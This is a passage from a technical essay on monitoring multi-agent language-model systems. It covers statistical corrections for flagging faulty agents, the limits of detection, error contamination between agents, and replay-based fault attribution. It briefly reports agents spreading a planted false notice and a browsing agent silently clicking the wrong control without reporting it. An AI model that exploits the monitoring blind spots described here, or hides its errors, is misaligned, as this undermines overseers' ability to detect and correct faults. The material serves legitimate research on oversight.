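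| One faulty agent among 100 | 800,000 | 109 |
| Ten agents among 100, changing together | 80,000 | 90 |

A single fault takes about 50% longer to identify when 100 agents are monitored instead of one. When ten agents change together, e-d-BH saves about half of that extra time, because each agent it flags lowers the threshold for flagging the others.

The calculation follows only the average path and ignores evidence from before the change. Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured how long each rule took to flag 80% of the ten or 50 streams that changed at check 101 in their simulations. They did not simulate the case of only one faulty agent. The next table compares their results with the same first-order calculation for eight and 40 flags. It includes SHEREF, a rule for sensor networks that applies e-BH to the Shiryaev–Roberts statistics divided by the current time t.

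| Rule and threshold | Any flag within 400 checks, all healthy | Ten changes: calculated / simulated | Fifty changes: calculated / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, 8,000 | 97% | 72 / 61 | 72 / 68 |
| e-d-BH, 800,000/r | 3.1% | 92 / 85 | 79 / 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni, 800,000 | 3.1% | 109 / 104 | 109 / 112 |
| SHEREF, 2,000t/r | 5.9% | 86 / 77 | 72 / 68 |

The separate charts correct for the 400 checks but not for the 100 streams, so they raise a false alarm in nearly every healthy run. e-d-BH raises one in about 3% of healthy runs, but it takes 24 more checks than the separate charts to detect a change in ten streams and nine more to detect a change in 50. SHEREF detects changes faster than e-d-BH because its threshold is lower before check 400, but its guarantee covers only checks fixed in advance.

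An operator who acts at the first flag will not get a complete list. When 50 streams changed at check 101, e-d-BH produced its first list about 29 checks later and correctly flagged two streams on average. Gandy and Lau's method, with its level divided by 400 to allow the operator to act at any time, took about 38 checks and correctly flagged 1.8 on average. Without that adjustment, the method's first list had an FDR of 62%, mostly because it had flagged a stream before any had changed.

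The number of checks needed to identify a faulty agent grows slowly as agents are added, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. By the first-order calculation, identifying one faulty agent among 10,000 would take about 146 checks, twice as many as if it were monitored alone. Large faults require few extra checks. A shift of three standard deviations adds 4.5 to the logarithm of L at each check, so identifying the faulty agent takes about two checks if it is monitored alone and about three if it is among 100, provided the operator has chosen L for a shift of that size.

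Most of this speed comes from using the results of earlier checks. An operator could instead use ordinary control charts and apply Bonferroni to all 40,000 tests in the period, which would set the limits at about 4.85 standard deviations. This would also keep the chance of any false flag within 400 checks at or below 5%. But each check would be judged on its own, so a three-sigma fault would take about 31 checks to detect instead of three.

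Better methods are unlikely to reduce the delay by much in this setting. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that, for independent streams with normal noise, no rule with the same bound on the FDR can have a shorter worst-case delay to first order as α becomes very small. The reason is that a fault in one agent is no evidence against another, so each flag has to rest on the evidence from the agent itself. (A system-level alarm can come sooner because it can pool evidence from several agents.)

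The version with no time limit is slower. By the same first-order calculation, it would need about 135 checks to identify one agent among 100 if the fault began at check 101, and about 208 if it began at check 10,000. With e-d-BH at its original α, the number of checks stays at 109 in both cases, but the bound on the FDR exceeds 100% by check 10,000.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The simulations gave each rule the exact distribution of healthy behaviour, which an operator has to estimate. Suppose the estimated mean for one agent is too low by 0.04 standard deviations, about the usual error with a baseline of 625 checks. The factor L then averages 1.02 instead of 1 while that agent is healthy. Because the factors multiply, the expected value of the e-detector after 400 checks is about 150,000 instead of 400. A few extreme runs dominate this expected value, so it exaggerates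 the practical effect, but the agent's false-flag rate would still be several times too high and the formal guarantee would no longer hold.

An agent that learns has no fixed healthy distribution, so an e-detector will eventually flag its ordinary drift as a change, as a chart with a fixed baseline does. None of the corrections can prevent this, because they limit only the flags caused by chance, and these flags are caused by a wrong model of normal behaviour.

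Choosing L also requires guessing the size of the fault. With the formula for normal data, evidence accumulates only if the real shift is more than half the one the operator chose. An e-detector designed for shifts of three standard deviations would find a lasting shift of half a standard deviation only by luck. One designed for shifts of half a standard deviation would still find a shift of three standard deviations among 100 agents, but in about ten checks instead of three. Guessing too low is therefore much safer than guessing too high. The operator could instead estimate the size of the change from the data, but Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave open how much delay this adds.

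The data do not have to be normally distributed. If a healthy agent's values are symmetric around a known centre, the factor can be 1.5 for a value above the centre and 0.5 for one below it. An extreme value then cannot produce a flag by itself. In simulations that used this factor with heavy-tailed noise, e-d-BH identified changed streams sooner than e-d-Bonferroni, even when the streams had a correlation of 0.5.

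The guarantee holds even when agents depend on each other, as long as a healthy agent's next factor still averages at most one, given everything the monitor has seen of all the agents. This condition excludes some cases that matter here, such as one stream repeating another with a delay. The earlier stream then reveals what the delayed one is about to do, and a stopping rule can exploit this. The guarantee also covers only the agents on the current list and allows each agent to change only once, so it does not by itself cover an operator who keeps old flags, or who repairs an agent and goes on monitoring it.

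### Where these corrections come from and who uses them

Gandy and Lau designed their charts with hospitals in mind. A factory can stop a machine and reset its chart after an alarm, but a hospital will rarely close because its results have deteriorated. Their charts therefore keep running after a flag, with a ceiling that lets them come down soon after performance recovers. In one example, a stream was faulty from time 20 to time 60. The chart with the ceiling flagged it from 33 to 66, while the same chart without the ceiling kept flagging it until 86. An operator who cannot take an agent out of service also needs a chart that keeps running and comes down soon after recovery. Gandy and Lau tested their charts by simulating 100 independent streams over 100 time points, and the FDR stayed below 5%.

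They cite earlier work on monitoring hospitals and factories. Li and Tsung test the stages of a production process and use the correction to help find the faulty stage. This is similar to finding a faulty agent in a team where each agent works on the previous one's output.

In sensor networks, SHEREF can handle sensors that join and leave during monitoring, as agents often do. Halme and Koivunen describe a related problem in radio networks, where devices look for unused channels and must limit the total interference they cause. Bartroff and Song developed a sequential form of Benjamini–Hochberg for clinical trials with many outcomes, which lets researchers stop measuring one outcome while continuing with the rest. They also name databases of drug side effects, disease clusters and industrial quality control as possible uses. Online versions of FDR control work when the total number of tests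 isn't known in advance, so they would suit a system that keeps creating new agents. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) lists A/B testing, genomics and clinical trials among the fields with tests on this scale.

Monitors of language-model agents do not yet appear to use any of these corrections across agents. Bridgeford and Helm run 99 tests per interval without correction. Helm and colleagues use a single system-level chart, so they need no correction across agents. Sadhuka and colleagues control false alarms over the steps of one agent's run. *CADS* (2026) comes closest to using the newer methods for this purpose. It applies e-values and e-BH to experiments that a language model proposes in biological screening, but it measures how much the model's proposals contribute and does not look for faulty agents.

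The existing tests could supply the evidence for such a monitor. If an agent is healthy and its p-value is valid, 1/(2√p) has an expected value of at most one, so it can serve as the factor L. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles gives a factor of at most 15.8, and five results at that maximum in a row would take an agent past the threshold of 800,000. The test's minimum p-value, which prevents it from flagging a lone agent after correction, would then only delay the flag by a few checks. Each check would need its own batch of old answers for comparison, because reusing a batch makes the p-values from different checks dependent. The operator would also have to use the split-sample form of Bridgeford and Helm's test, or something equally well calibrated, because the original form's excess false rejections would accumulate from check to check.

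## Which faults each level can see

Whether a system-level chart or a set of agent-level tests is more sensitive depends mainly on how many agents a fault affects. With 100 independent agents, the comparison is fair if each level raises a false alarm at about 0.27% of checks. The system-level chart then uses three-sigma limits on the agents' average, whose standard error is a tenth of one agent's standard deviation. Each agent's own chart uses the Bonferroni limit of 4.2 standard deviations.

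If one agent shifts by four standard deviations, the average across agents moves by only 0.4 standard errors, and the chart of the average raises an alarm at about 0.5% of checks. The agent's own chart raises an alarm at about 42% of checks, even with its wider limit.

If 30 agents each shift by one standard deviation, their average moves by three standard errors, and its chart raises an alarm in half of all checks. Each agent's own chart raises an alarm in less than 0.1% of checks, and at least one of the 30 does so in about 2%.

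When m of N agents shift by δ standard deviations, the average moves by mδ/√N standard errors. The table gives the shift at which each level has a 50% chance of raising an alarm at a single check.

| Faulty agents out of 100 | Chart of the average | At least one agent-level flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The average becomes more sensitive than agent-by-agent monitoring when about 12 agents are faulty, if they all shift in the same direction. If 15 of the 30 agents in the example had shifted up and 15 down by the same amount, the average would not have moved.

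An operator who doesn't know how many agents a fault will affect can run both levels and split the false-alarm rate equally between them. This raises the limits from 3.0 to 3.2 for the average and from 4.2 to 4.35 for each agent. The combined monitor catches the single faulty agent in about 36% of checks instead of 42%, and the 30 weak faults in about 42% instead of 50%. These losses are small compared with the loss from monitoring only the wrong level.

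### Summaries that keep rare signals

Dilution comes from averaging, so a system-level monitor can avoid it by using a different summary, such as the largest deviation of any agent. A chart of this maximum with a limit of 4.2 raises an alarm at exactly the same checks as the 100 Bonferroni charts, and the operator can look up which agent produced the value.

Neither the average nor the maximum is well suited to detecting a fault that weakly affects a few dozen agents out of thousands. Donoho and Jin studied this kind of problem in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). One of their examples is detecting a biological attack early, when a few places report slightly more of some symptom than usual and none stands out.

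Their method develops an idea from John Tukey's class notes of 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's score measures the difference:

HC(α) = √N · (share of tests significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

The psychologist's score is −0.43. Tukey suggested treating a score of 2 or more as evidence of a real effect somewhere among the tests. Donoho and Jin compute the score at every significance level α up to a ceiling such as 0.5 and take the highest value, which they call higher criticism. The operator then doesn't have to guess how many agents are faulty or how far they have shifted.

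Suppose that 40 of 10,000 agents shift upwards by 2.5 standard deviations. On average, about 2.3 healthy agents and 6.3 faulty ones would exceed 3.5 standard deviations, which gives a mean higher criticism score of 4.2 at that threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, the limit for higher criticism is about 4.5, and this threshold alone is enough to raise an alarm at more than a third of checks. With the same false-alarm rate, charts for upward shifts would raise an alarm at about 22% of checks if they tracked the maximum across agents and about 4% if they tracked the average.

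The limit of 4.5 is interpolated from simulated limits in Donoho and Jin (2015), *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. The simulated limits barely change between 1,000 and 125,000 tests. They apply to a version of the score that leaves out p-values of 1/N or less. If those p-values are included, a single very small one can produce a very large score, and the limit for a 0.1% false-alarm rate rises from about 5 to more than 30.

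The restriction makes this version almost useless for finding a single faulty agent. However badly that agent has gone wrong, it adds only one to the number of significant tests, which raises the score by about one at most. An operator who uses higher criticism should therefore also chart the maximum.

Higher criticism also depends heavily on well-calibrated p-values. Bridgeford and Helm's original agent-level test flagged about 7% of unchanged agents at the 5% level. That excess adds about 0.9 to the score at that level with 100 agents, but 9.2 with 10,000, enough to set off the alarm at nearly every check of a healthy system. Donoho and Jin encountered a calibration problem in data on 3,571 genes from leukaemia patients. The overall score's p-value was about 0.00005 when they assumed normally distributed statistics, but about 0.01 when they estimated it by shuffling the data.

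Cai and Wu (2012) proved in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that higher criticism remains optimal for a broad class of distributions, so the statistics do not have to be normal.

### How large a shift must be

There are limits to what any method can detect or identify, and Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, set them out together. They write the share of faulty agents as N^(−β) and the size of each agent's shift, in standard deviations, as

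τ = √(2r · log N),

where log is the natural logarithm. A larger β means that faults are rarer, and a larger r means that they are stronger. As N grows, each goal becomes achievable once r passes a boundary.

- **Detecting that some agents are faulty:** r > β − 1/2 if β is between 1/2 and 3/4, and r > (1 − √(1 − β))² if β is between 3/4 and 1.
- **Identifying most of the faulty agents:** r > β.
- **Identifying exactly the faulty agents:** r > (1 + √(1 − β))².

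The formula for detection is the Donoho–Jin detection boundary. Below this boundary, every test becomes no better than guessing as the number of agents grows, even if the operator knows β and r. Above it, the operator can use higher criticism without knowing either value, and its error probabilities tend to zero.

At β = 1/2, √N agents are faulty, which is ten out of 100 or 100 out of 10,000. When more agents than this are faulty and shift in the same direction, the average works well. When fewer are faulty, summaries that give weight to every agent work poorly. Donoho and Jin proved that in that case Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, cannot detect shifts of up to √(2 log N). The maximum is as good as any method only when the number of faulty agents is at most about the fourth root of N, which is ten out of 10,000.

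With 10,000 agents, of which about 40 are faulty, β is 0.6 and √(2 log N) is 4.29. The boundaries are then as follows.

| Goal | Boundary for r | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that some agents are faulty | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| Identify most of them | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| Identify all of them and no others | 2.67 | 7.0 |

According to theory, if a shift lies between 1.4 and 3.3, a system-level alarm can be right even though no method could identify most of the faulty agents, because too many healthy agents look just as suspicious. Collecting more answers from each agent would help, but going from the detection boundary to the boundary for identifying most of the faulty agents takes six times as many.

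These figures are asymptotic guides, and the one for detection is far too optimistic for 10,000 agents. Let ε be the chance that an agent is faulty. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no test with false-alarm rate α can raise an alarm in the faulty system more often than

α + √(α(1 − α) · D), where D = (1 + ε²(e^(τ²) − 1))^N − 1.

With α = 0.0027, ε = 0.004 and τ = 1.4, that limit is about 7% of checks. Higher criticism needs a shift of about 2.6 to raise an alarm at half of all checks.

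Donoho and Jin warn that detection close to the boundary can require enormous samples. In one of their calculations, √N of the N tests have a real effect with r = 0.05, which is detectable in theory. Even with ten billion tests, the expected score at the most informative level is 2.3, while the highest score in purely random data is typically about 2.5.

The boundaries for identification match what happens with 10,000 agents more closely. At a shift of 3.3, the cut-off with the fewest expected errors flags about half of the 40 faulty agents, along with four or five healthy ones. At a shift of 7.0, the list of flagged agents is exactly right about 80% of the time. In practice, then, detecting the fault takes a shift of about 2.6, and finding many of the agents responsible takes about 3.3. An operator could close that gap by collecting about 60% more answers from each agent.

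All these calculations treat the agents as independent. Jin and Ke show that the same formula for the detection boundary holds for correlated data if each measurement depends directly on only a few others. Reaching that boundary requires knowing the dependencies or estimating them well, which an operator who can only query the agents may be unable to do.

### Combining evidence over agents and time

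A monitor that adds up evidence over time as well as over agents can find weaker faults than these. Mei's method, a simple one, runs a CUSUM chart for each agent and raises an alarm when the sum of the charts' values reaches a limit. Halme and Koivunen note that the method also works well when the affected streams do not all change at the same time, as might happen when a fault spreads.

The healthy agents' charts also fluctuate, and in a plain sum their noise can hide a few faulty agents. Xie and Siegmund's mixture statistic reduces this problem by giving weak evidence very little weight. For every possible starting time in a recent window, it computes how many standard errors each agent's average since then has risen above normal. If that number is U, the agent contributes

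log(1 − p + p · exp(U²/2)),

where p is a guess at the share of affected agents and a negative U counts as zero. With p = 0.1, an agent at U = 1 contributes 0.06 and one at U = 4 contributes 5.7. The agent at 4 therefore counts as much as about 90 agents at 1, whereas in a sum of squares it would count as much as 16. A method due to Chan applies a similar transformation to CUSUM statistics.

Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated streams, with every method's ARL set to about 1,000 checks. They spread a change of fixed total size over 1, 25, 50 or 100 of the streams. The methods of Xie and Siegmund and of Chan were among the fastest when the change affected very few streams. As it affected more, their advantage narrowed, and a method that estimates all the shifts jointly and shrinks the estimates towards zero became more competitive. The operator's choice of summary therefore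 depends partly on how many agents they expect a fault to affect.

### How much longer it takes to name an agent

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared such system-level alarms with their own methods, e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni, which flag particular streams. They simulated 50 independent streams, with either 5 or 25 changing at check 101, and set every method's threshold for an ARL of 1,000. The table gives the mean number of checks from the change to the first alarm, excluding runs with an alarm before the change.

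| Method | 5 streams, shift 0.4 | 25 streams, shift 0.4 | 5 streams, shift 0.75 | 25 streams, shift 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH (names streams) | 43.6 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| e-d-Bonferroni (names streams) | 44.1 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| Mei (alarm only) | 37.2 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Xie and Siegmund (alarm only) | 33.9 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Chan (alarm only) | 43.7 | 8.8 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

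When half the streams changed, the fastest system-level alarm came about 70% sooner than the first flag from e-d-BH. With a shift of 0.4, this lead was about 19 checks, during which an operator running both would know that something was wrong but not which streams had changed. When only five streams changed, the fastest alarm came 22–29% sooner, and with the smaller shift Chan's method was no faster than e-d-BH.

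Even with five changed streams, some of the system-level advantage may come from how the thresholds were set. With the smaller shift, the methods of Xie and Siegmund and of Chan raised a false alarm before check 101 in about 9% of runs, compared with 2.6% for e-d-BH. A method with a constant false-alarm rate and an ARL of 1,000 would do so in about 9.5% of runs. The e-d-BH statistics start at zero and take time to build up, so the method raises unusually few alarms at first, which is not visible from the equal ARLs.

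The system-level methods gain speed by pooling evidence across streams, which a flag on a single stream cannot do. With a shift of 0.4, each changed stream adds an average of 0.08 per check to the logarithm of the evidence, so 25 streams add 2. By a first-order calculation, an operator who knew in advance which 25 streams would change would need roughly log(1,000)/2, or 3.5, checks. Mei's method, which does not require that knowledge, took 8.0 checks.

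Dandapanthula and Ramdas did not simulate a change in only one stream. In that case, a system-level alarm would have no other changed streams to pool evidence from, so its advantage should be small at best.

### A test for a whole group of agents

The closest comparison of the two levels on language-model agents uses the group-level test of Bridgeford and Helm. For two times, t and t′, this paired energy test computes

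E = 2 · D(t, t′) − D(t) − D(t′).

D(t) is the average distance on the TDKPS map between two different agents at time t, and D(t′) is the same average at time t′. D(t, t′) is the average distance between one agent at time t and a different agent at time t′. If three agents at 0, 1 and 2 on a line all move up by 3 between t and t′, D(t) and D(t′) are both 4/3 and D(t, t′) is 3, so E is 2 × 3 − 4/3 − 4/3, or about 3.3.

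In the simulations, every member of the changed group shifted in the same way. With 25 queries and ten answers to each, power rose from about 50% for groups of ten agents to more than 95% for groups of 80. Tests that did not track individual agents had almost no power in the same settings, including one that used the same map. The lasting differences between agents were probably much larger than the shift, and comparing each agent with itself over time removes those differences.

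The group test also needs roughly a million times less computation than the agent-level test for the same number of shuffles. Each random swap of the agents' dates takes on the order of N² operations, or about 10,000 for the 99 simulated members of Congress. An agent-level shuffle takes about 100 million, and the operator has to repeat the procedure for all 99 agents. The group test does not reduce the number of queries, because the map still requires answers from every agent.

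Bridgeford and Helm used the Congress data to check whether the two levels agreed about when the agents had changed. For each of the 13 intervals, they combined the agent-level p-values with Fisher's method and compared the result with the group-level p-value. Kendall's tau was 0.69 for Republicans, 0.43 for Democrats and 0.62 for all 99 agents. If there are no ties, the two methods put about 84% of pairs of intervals in the same order for Republicans and about 71% for Democrats, compared with 50% by chance.

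The pattern of group-level results over time also hardly depended on which embedding model turned the answers into numbers. Rank correlations between the results from four such models were all above 0.99. The correlations were lower, at 0.81–0.87, when Bridgeford and Helm varied the number of tweets each agent received with a question, but varying that number can change the answers themselves.

This agreement is good evidence that the group test can replace 99 separate tests when the operator wants to know whether a population has changed. However, the pandemic affected the whole of Congress, so many agents changed together and the comparison does not test the case of one faulty agent. It is even less informative about that case because Fisher's method, like the group test, is weak when few agents have changed.

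The formula for E suggests that the group test would be very bad at detecting a single faulty agent. E is an average over pairs of agents, and a pair contributes only if both agents have moved. If the agent at 2 in the example moves to 100 while the others stay at 0 and 1, the average distance is 4/3 before the move, 200/3 after it and 34 across the two times. E is then 68 − 4/3 − 200/3, which is zero. In a real system, random variation moves every agent slightly, so E would not be exactly zero, but it would still barely reflect how far the faulty agent had moved. The map already shows the distance each agent has moved, and a chart of the largest distance would show such a fault immediately.

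## Whether a fault can be assigned to one agent when agents influence each other

A fault in one agent can change the behaviour of another. Dandapanthula and Ramdas use error rates that count a flag as false only if the flagged agent's behaviour has not yet changed. If agent A misleads agent B, both have changed, so a flag on B counts as correct even though A is the agent that needs repair.

### Three agents that change one after another

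Suppose that, in the machine parts example, the supplier's page stays the same but a model update makes the search agent misread prices quoted per box. The misreading begins at check 101 and affects only a few suppliers, so the search agent's measured behaviour shifts by just one standard deviation. The planning agent starts choosing other suppliers at check 105, and its behaviour shifts by three standard deviations. The ordering agent's orders shift by two standard deviations at check 107.

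The operator monitors all three with e-d-Bonferroni and allows an error of 0.05 over 400 checks, so the threshold is 3/(0.05/400) = 24,000. If each e-detector suits the shift that occurs, the first-order calculation gives these times.

| Agent | Behaviour changes | Shift in standard deviations | Monitor flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Check 101 | 1 | Check 121 |
| Planning | Check 105 | 3 | Check 107 |
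| Ordering | Check 107 | 2 | Check 112 |

All three flags are correct, but the monitor flags the planning agent first, 14 checks before it flags the agent that started the fault. An operator who acts on the first flag will repair an agent that still works exactly as it did before the fault.

The operator could instead estimate when each agent changed and blame the one that changed first. Here that rule would select the search agent, provided the estimates are accurate enough. The usual estimate is the time that best splits an agent's record into before and after the change. For a shift of one standard deviation, the standard error of this estimate is about five checks. Under a large-sample approximation, the estimate for the search agent is at least four checks late about one time in eight, in which case the search agent no longer appears to have changed before the planning agent.

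If the operator checks once a day and the misread price passes through all three agents within an hour, more precise estimates would not help, because all three changes appear at the same check. The earliest change may also be harmless. If the ordering agent had received a better model at check 90, an operator following the rule would blame it.

A controlled replay gives each agent saved inputs from before check 101 and compares its behaviour with what it did then. The planning agent makes the same choices as before when given an old price file, and the ordering agent places the same orders when given an old plan. The search agent misreads an old page that it used to read correctly, so it is the only agent that has itself changed. In the original example, where only the supplier's page had changed, all three agents would behave as they did before, and the operator would know to look outside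 the system.

The replay has to restore the agent's memory as well as its inputs. Bridgeford and Helm use a fixed set of test queries, but a sound agent that has stored another agent's error may still answer them differently.

### How far one fault can spread

Contamination is the spread of a faulty agent's outputs into the memory or behaviour of other agents. Helm and colleagues measured it in simulated systems of up to 100,000 agents, in which ten faulty agents sometimes answered with a fixed, irrelevant phrase. The table shows the share of the other agents that had the phrase in memory after 2,000 steps, averaged over 30 runs.

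| Average contacts per agent | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 62% | 10% | 1% |
| 99 | 100% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 999 | – | 100% | 58% | 8% |
| 9,999 | – | – | 70% | 11% |

The share of agents with the phrase in memory falls as the system grows and rises with the number of contacts. But 10% of 10,000 agents and 1% of 100,000 are both about 1,000 agents, or roughly 100 for each faulty one. Suppose a perfect test flagged only these agents and the ten faulty ones. Its false discovery rate would be zero, yet 99% of the roughly 1,010 flagged agents would only have picked up the phrase from another agent.

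These results come from a simple program that stood in for the language models. When it retrieved a phrase, it repeated it 80% of the time, about as often as the real models did. Contamination also depended heavily on the number of questions in the pool. The table is for a pool of 500, and with only 50, a single faulty agent contaminated all the others at every group size and number of contacts tested. The simulated agents never checked an answer against an outside source, so more careful agents might spread an error less.

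Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied error cascades in teams of real language models. They built teams of three or four agents with each of six common frameworks. They planted one false statement in the first agent's instructions, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had. Some teams included a reviewer, but that did not stop the spread.

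How the error spread depended on which agents could read which messages. In chains, it spread one agent at a time, so the order in which the agents changed would help an operator trace it. When all the agents shared one conversation, it reached every agent within three messages, which leaves very little time to tell the first change from the last.

In teams where a coordinator passes work to the workers, an error planted in the coordinator reached 100% of the agents, while one planted in a worker reached an average of 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. If every agent in such a team has adopted an error, the error probably started with the coordinator or at least passed through it.

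Xie and colleagues model the chance that an agent adopts the error at the next step as

1 − ∏ (1 − β · s(j)),

where the product runs over the agents j whose messages it reads, s(j) is the probability that agent j already has the error, and β is the chance that one such agent convinces a reader. For five agents that all read each other, they estimated β at 0.37. An agent that reads one affected colleague then has a 37% chance of adopting the error, and an agent that reads four has a chance of 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84%. In this model the last agent to change may have had four sources, so even a complete record of who read what would not identify a single one.

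They also derive a warning sign from the model, which is that an error should grow at first if βρ is greater than δ. Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the error at each step, and ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly messages feed back through it. A one-way chain has no feedback, so its ρ is zero and the condition is never met. But in their test on a chain of five agents, a planted codeword reached 92% of them. The purchasing agents form such a chain, so an operator who relied on this warning sign would be falsely reassured.

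Xie and colleagues propose tracing an error to its source with a lineage graph, which records every claim with its source, its time and the claims it depends on. When used to filter messages live, the graph kept an average of 89–94% of final results free of a planted error, depending on how strictly it checked claims. They did not measure how often it traced an error to the right agent.

### Influence, shared causes and shared measurement

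Two agents can also be statistically dependent without influencing each other, because they run on the same model, work in the same environment or share a position on the same map. These kinds of dependence affect the flags differently.

Causal influence makes more agents really change, so it adds correct flags. A correction for multiple testing cannot remove them, because it limits only the false ones. Influence can even improve the error rates. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that only the checks before an agent changes count towards the bound on false flags. In the three-agent chain, the expected number of false flags is therefore at most

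(0.000125/3) · (100 + 104 + 106) ≈ 0.013,

however long the monitor runs, compared with 0.05 for three healthy agents over 400 checks. After one agent has misled all the others, the monitor can no longer make a false discovery at all, and its flags say nothing about who started the fault.

Agents that run on the same model may share random variation, so their false flags come in bursts. Bonferroni, Holm and e-BH remain valid at a single check despite this dependence, but Benjamini–Hochberg may not. When monitoring continues over time, the guarantee for e-detectors can fail if one healthy agent's fluctuations predict another's.

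A shared cause can also change many agents at once, as when a supplier updates the model they all use or a pandemic alters what simulated members of Congress talk about. It is then correct to flag every agent that changed, although none of them is responsible. Bridgeford and Helm say that finding the cause of a shift requires controlled experiments or knowledge from outside their method.

An operator can remove part of a shared shift by comparing each agent with the median of the group. If an update moves all 100 agents by two standard deviations in the same direction, their distances from the median hardly change, and an agent with its own fault still stands out. This comparison fails once a fault has spread to more than half of the agents, because the median then moves with the fault and the agents still working properly stand out instead.

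The joint map itself makes the agents' measurements depend on one another, which is why Bridgeford and Helm's original test flags too many unchanged agents. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections do not solve this problem, because they allow any dependence between p-values but require each p-value to be valid on its own. The split-sample version of the test largely solves it. Bridgeford and Helm also suggest that an operator could estimate chance variation from periods in which nothing meaningful is known to have changed.

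### Changing a step and rerunning the task

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a finished record isn't enough to tell whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want claims about causes to rest on an experiment that restores the system to a point partway through a run, changes only the suspected cause and lets the system continue.

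Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, turned this idea into a method for repairing multi-agent systems. It has four steps.

1. A language model divides the record of a failed task into trials, each consisting of a plan and the attempt to carry it out.
2. For each trial, it proposes the agent and step at fault.
3. It writes a correction, either to the coordinating agent's plan or to an instruction the coordinator gave another agent.
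4. The system returns to the saved state before that step and continues with the correction, three times.

A proposal counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the correction in at least two reruns, the proposal is partly validated if those reruns made clear progress and refuted if they did not. All other proposals are inconclusive, usually because the agents did not follow the correction.

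| Source of the failed tasks | Trials | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, in Who&When | 72 | 18% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, in Who&When | 99 | 18% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Most tasks in AssistantBench and GAIA are research tasks with a checkable answer. On school mathematics problems, with a different agent framework, 49% of reruns succeeded. Two simpler methods, which had a model criticise the final answer and try again, solved none of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When.

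Some inconclusive results revealed faults that changing the instructions could not repair. The web-browsing agent had no command for jumping to the bottom of a page and could not process PDF files. After Ma and colleagues added the command and fixed the file handling, the method solved three tasks that had been inconclusive. Labeling the browsing agent's decision to scroll slowly as the fault would have hidden the missing command.

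The reruns are better evidence than a reading of the record, but a successful rerun does not prove that the suspected step caused the failure. Ma and colleagues do not compare their results with reruns from the same point without a correction. If 20% of those reruns succeeded, a useless correction would still pass the two-out-of-three rule 10% of the time. With four trials per task, the average for the GAIA tasks in Who&When, the chance of at least one false validation would be about 36%. Because of this multiple-testing problem, a larger number of suspects requires more reruns or a stricter rule. The model that writes the corrections is also given the right answer to the task, so a correction might succeed by steering the agents towards that answer.

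A rerun also has to start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and compared copies restored from each one with the live run. The copies behaved differently from the live run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. Copies of the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. The saved files had left out the position in the random number stream that decided when a tool failed, and saving it removed every difference.

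The final outcome was the same in all 24 states, so it is unclear how much such differences matter in practice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no paper on a method of this kind, including DoVer's, that reports how closely the restored runs match the originals.

### When several repairs work, or none does alone

Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each fix the same failed task, though they do not say how often this happens. This is a more serious problem for assigning fault to one agent than low accuracy is. In the machine parts example, either correcting the price or questioning the tenfold rise would have prevented the loss, and Who&When would assign the fault to the search agent only because its error came first.

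*CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success. By this definition, both agents are responsible for the overpayment. The number of steps found responsible can grow but not shrink as one tries more replacements.

The retailer's two agents may present the opposite problem. If the company has to change both agents' targets to stop the losses, a method that tests the effect of correcting one step at a time would find neither agent responsible.

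*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses such interactions. It reruns a step many times to see how the range of outcomes changes, and can divide responsibility between steps with Shapley values. A step's Shapley value is the average difference that correcting it makes, taken over every order in which the steps could be corrected. Correcting either agent prevents the overpayment, so only the first correction makes a difference. The retailer's problem is fixed only when both agents are corrected, so only the second correction makes a difference. Each agent is corrected first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so each gets half of the responsibility in both cases. An operator therefore needs the results for each combination of corrections, as well as the final shares, to tell whether repairing one agent is enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the method has been validated only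 on two synthetic models.

Human labels show the same ambiguity. When Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 GAIA failures in Who&When, they considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several strategies, each with its own possible error. In five, responsibility between agents was unclear, and in seven the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step (some cases had more than one problem). In one case, the coordinator told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. GPT-5's answer matched the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that some apparent attribution errors occur in cases with more than one reasonable answer.

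### The case for keeping a single label

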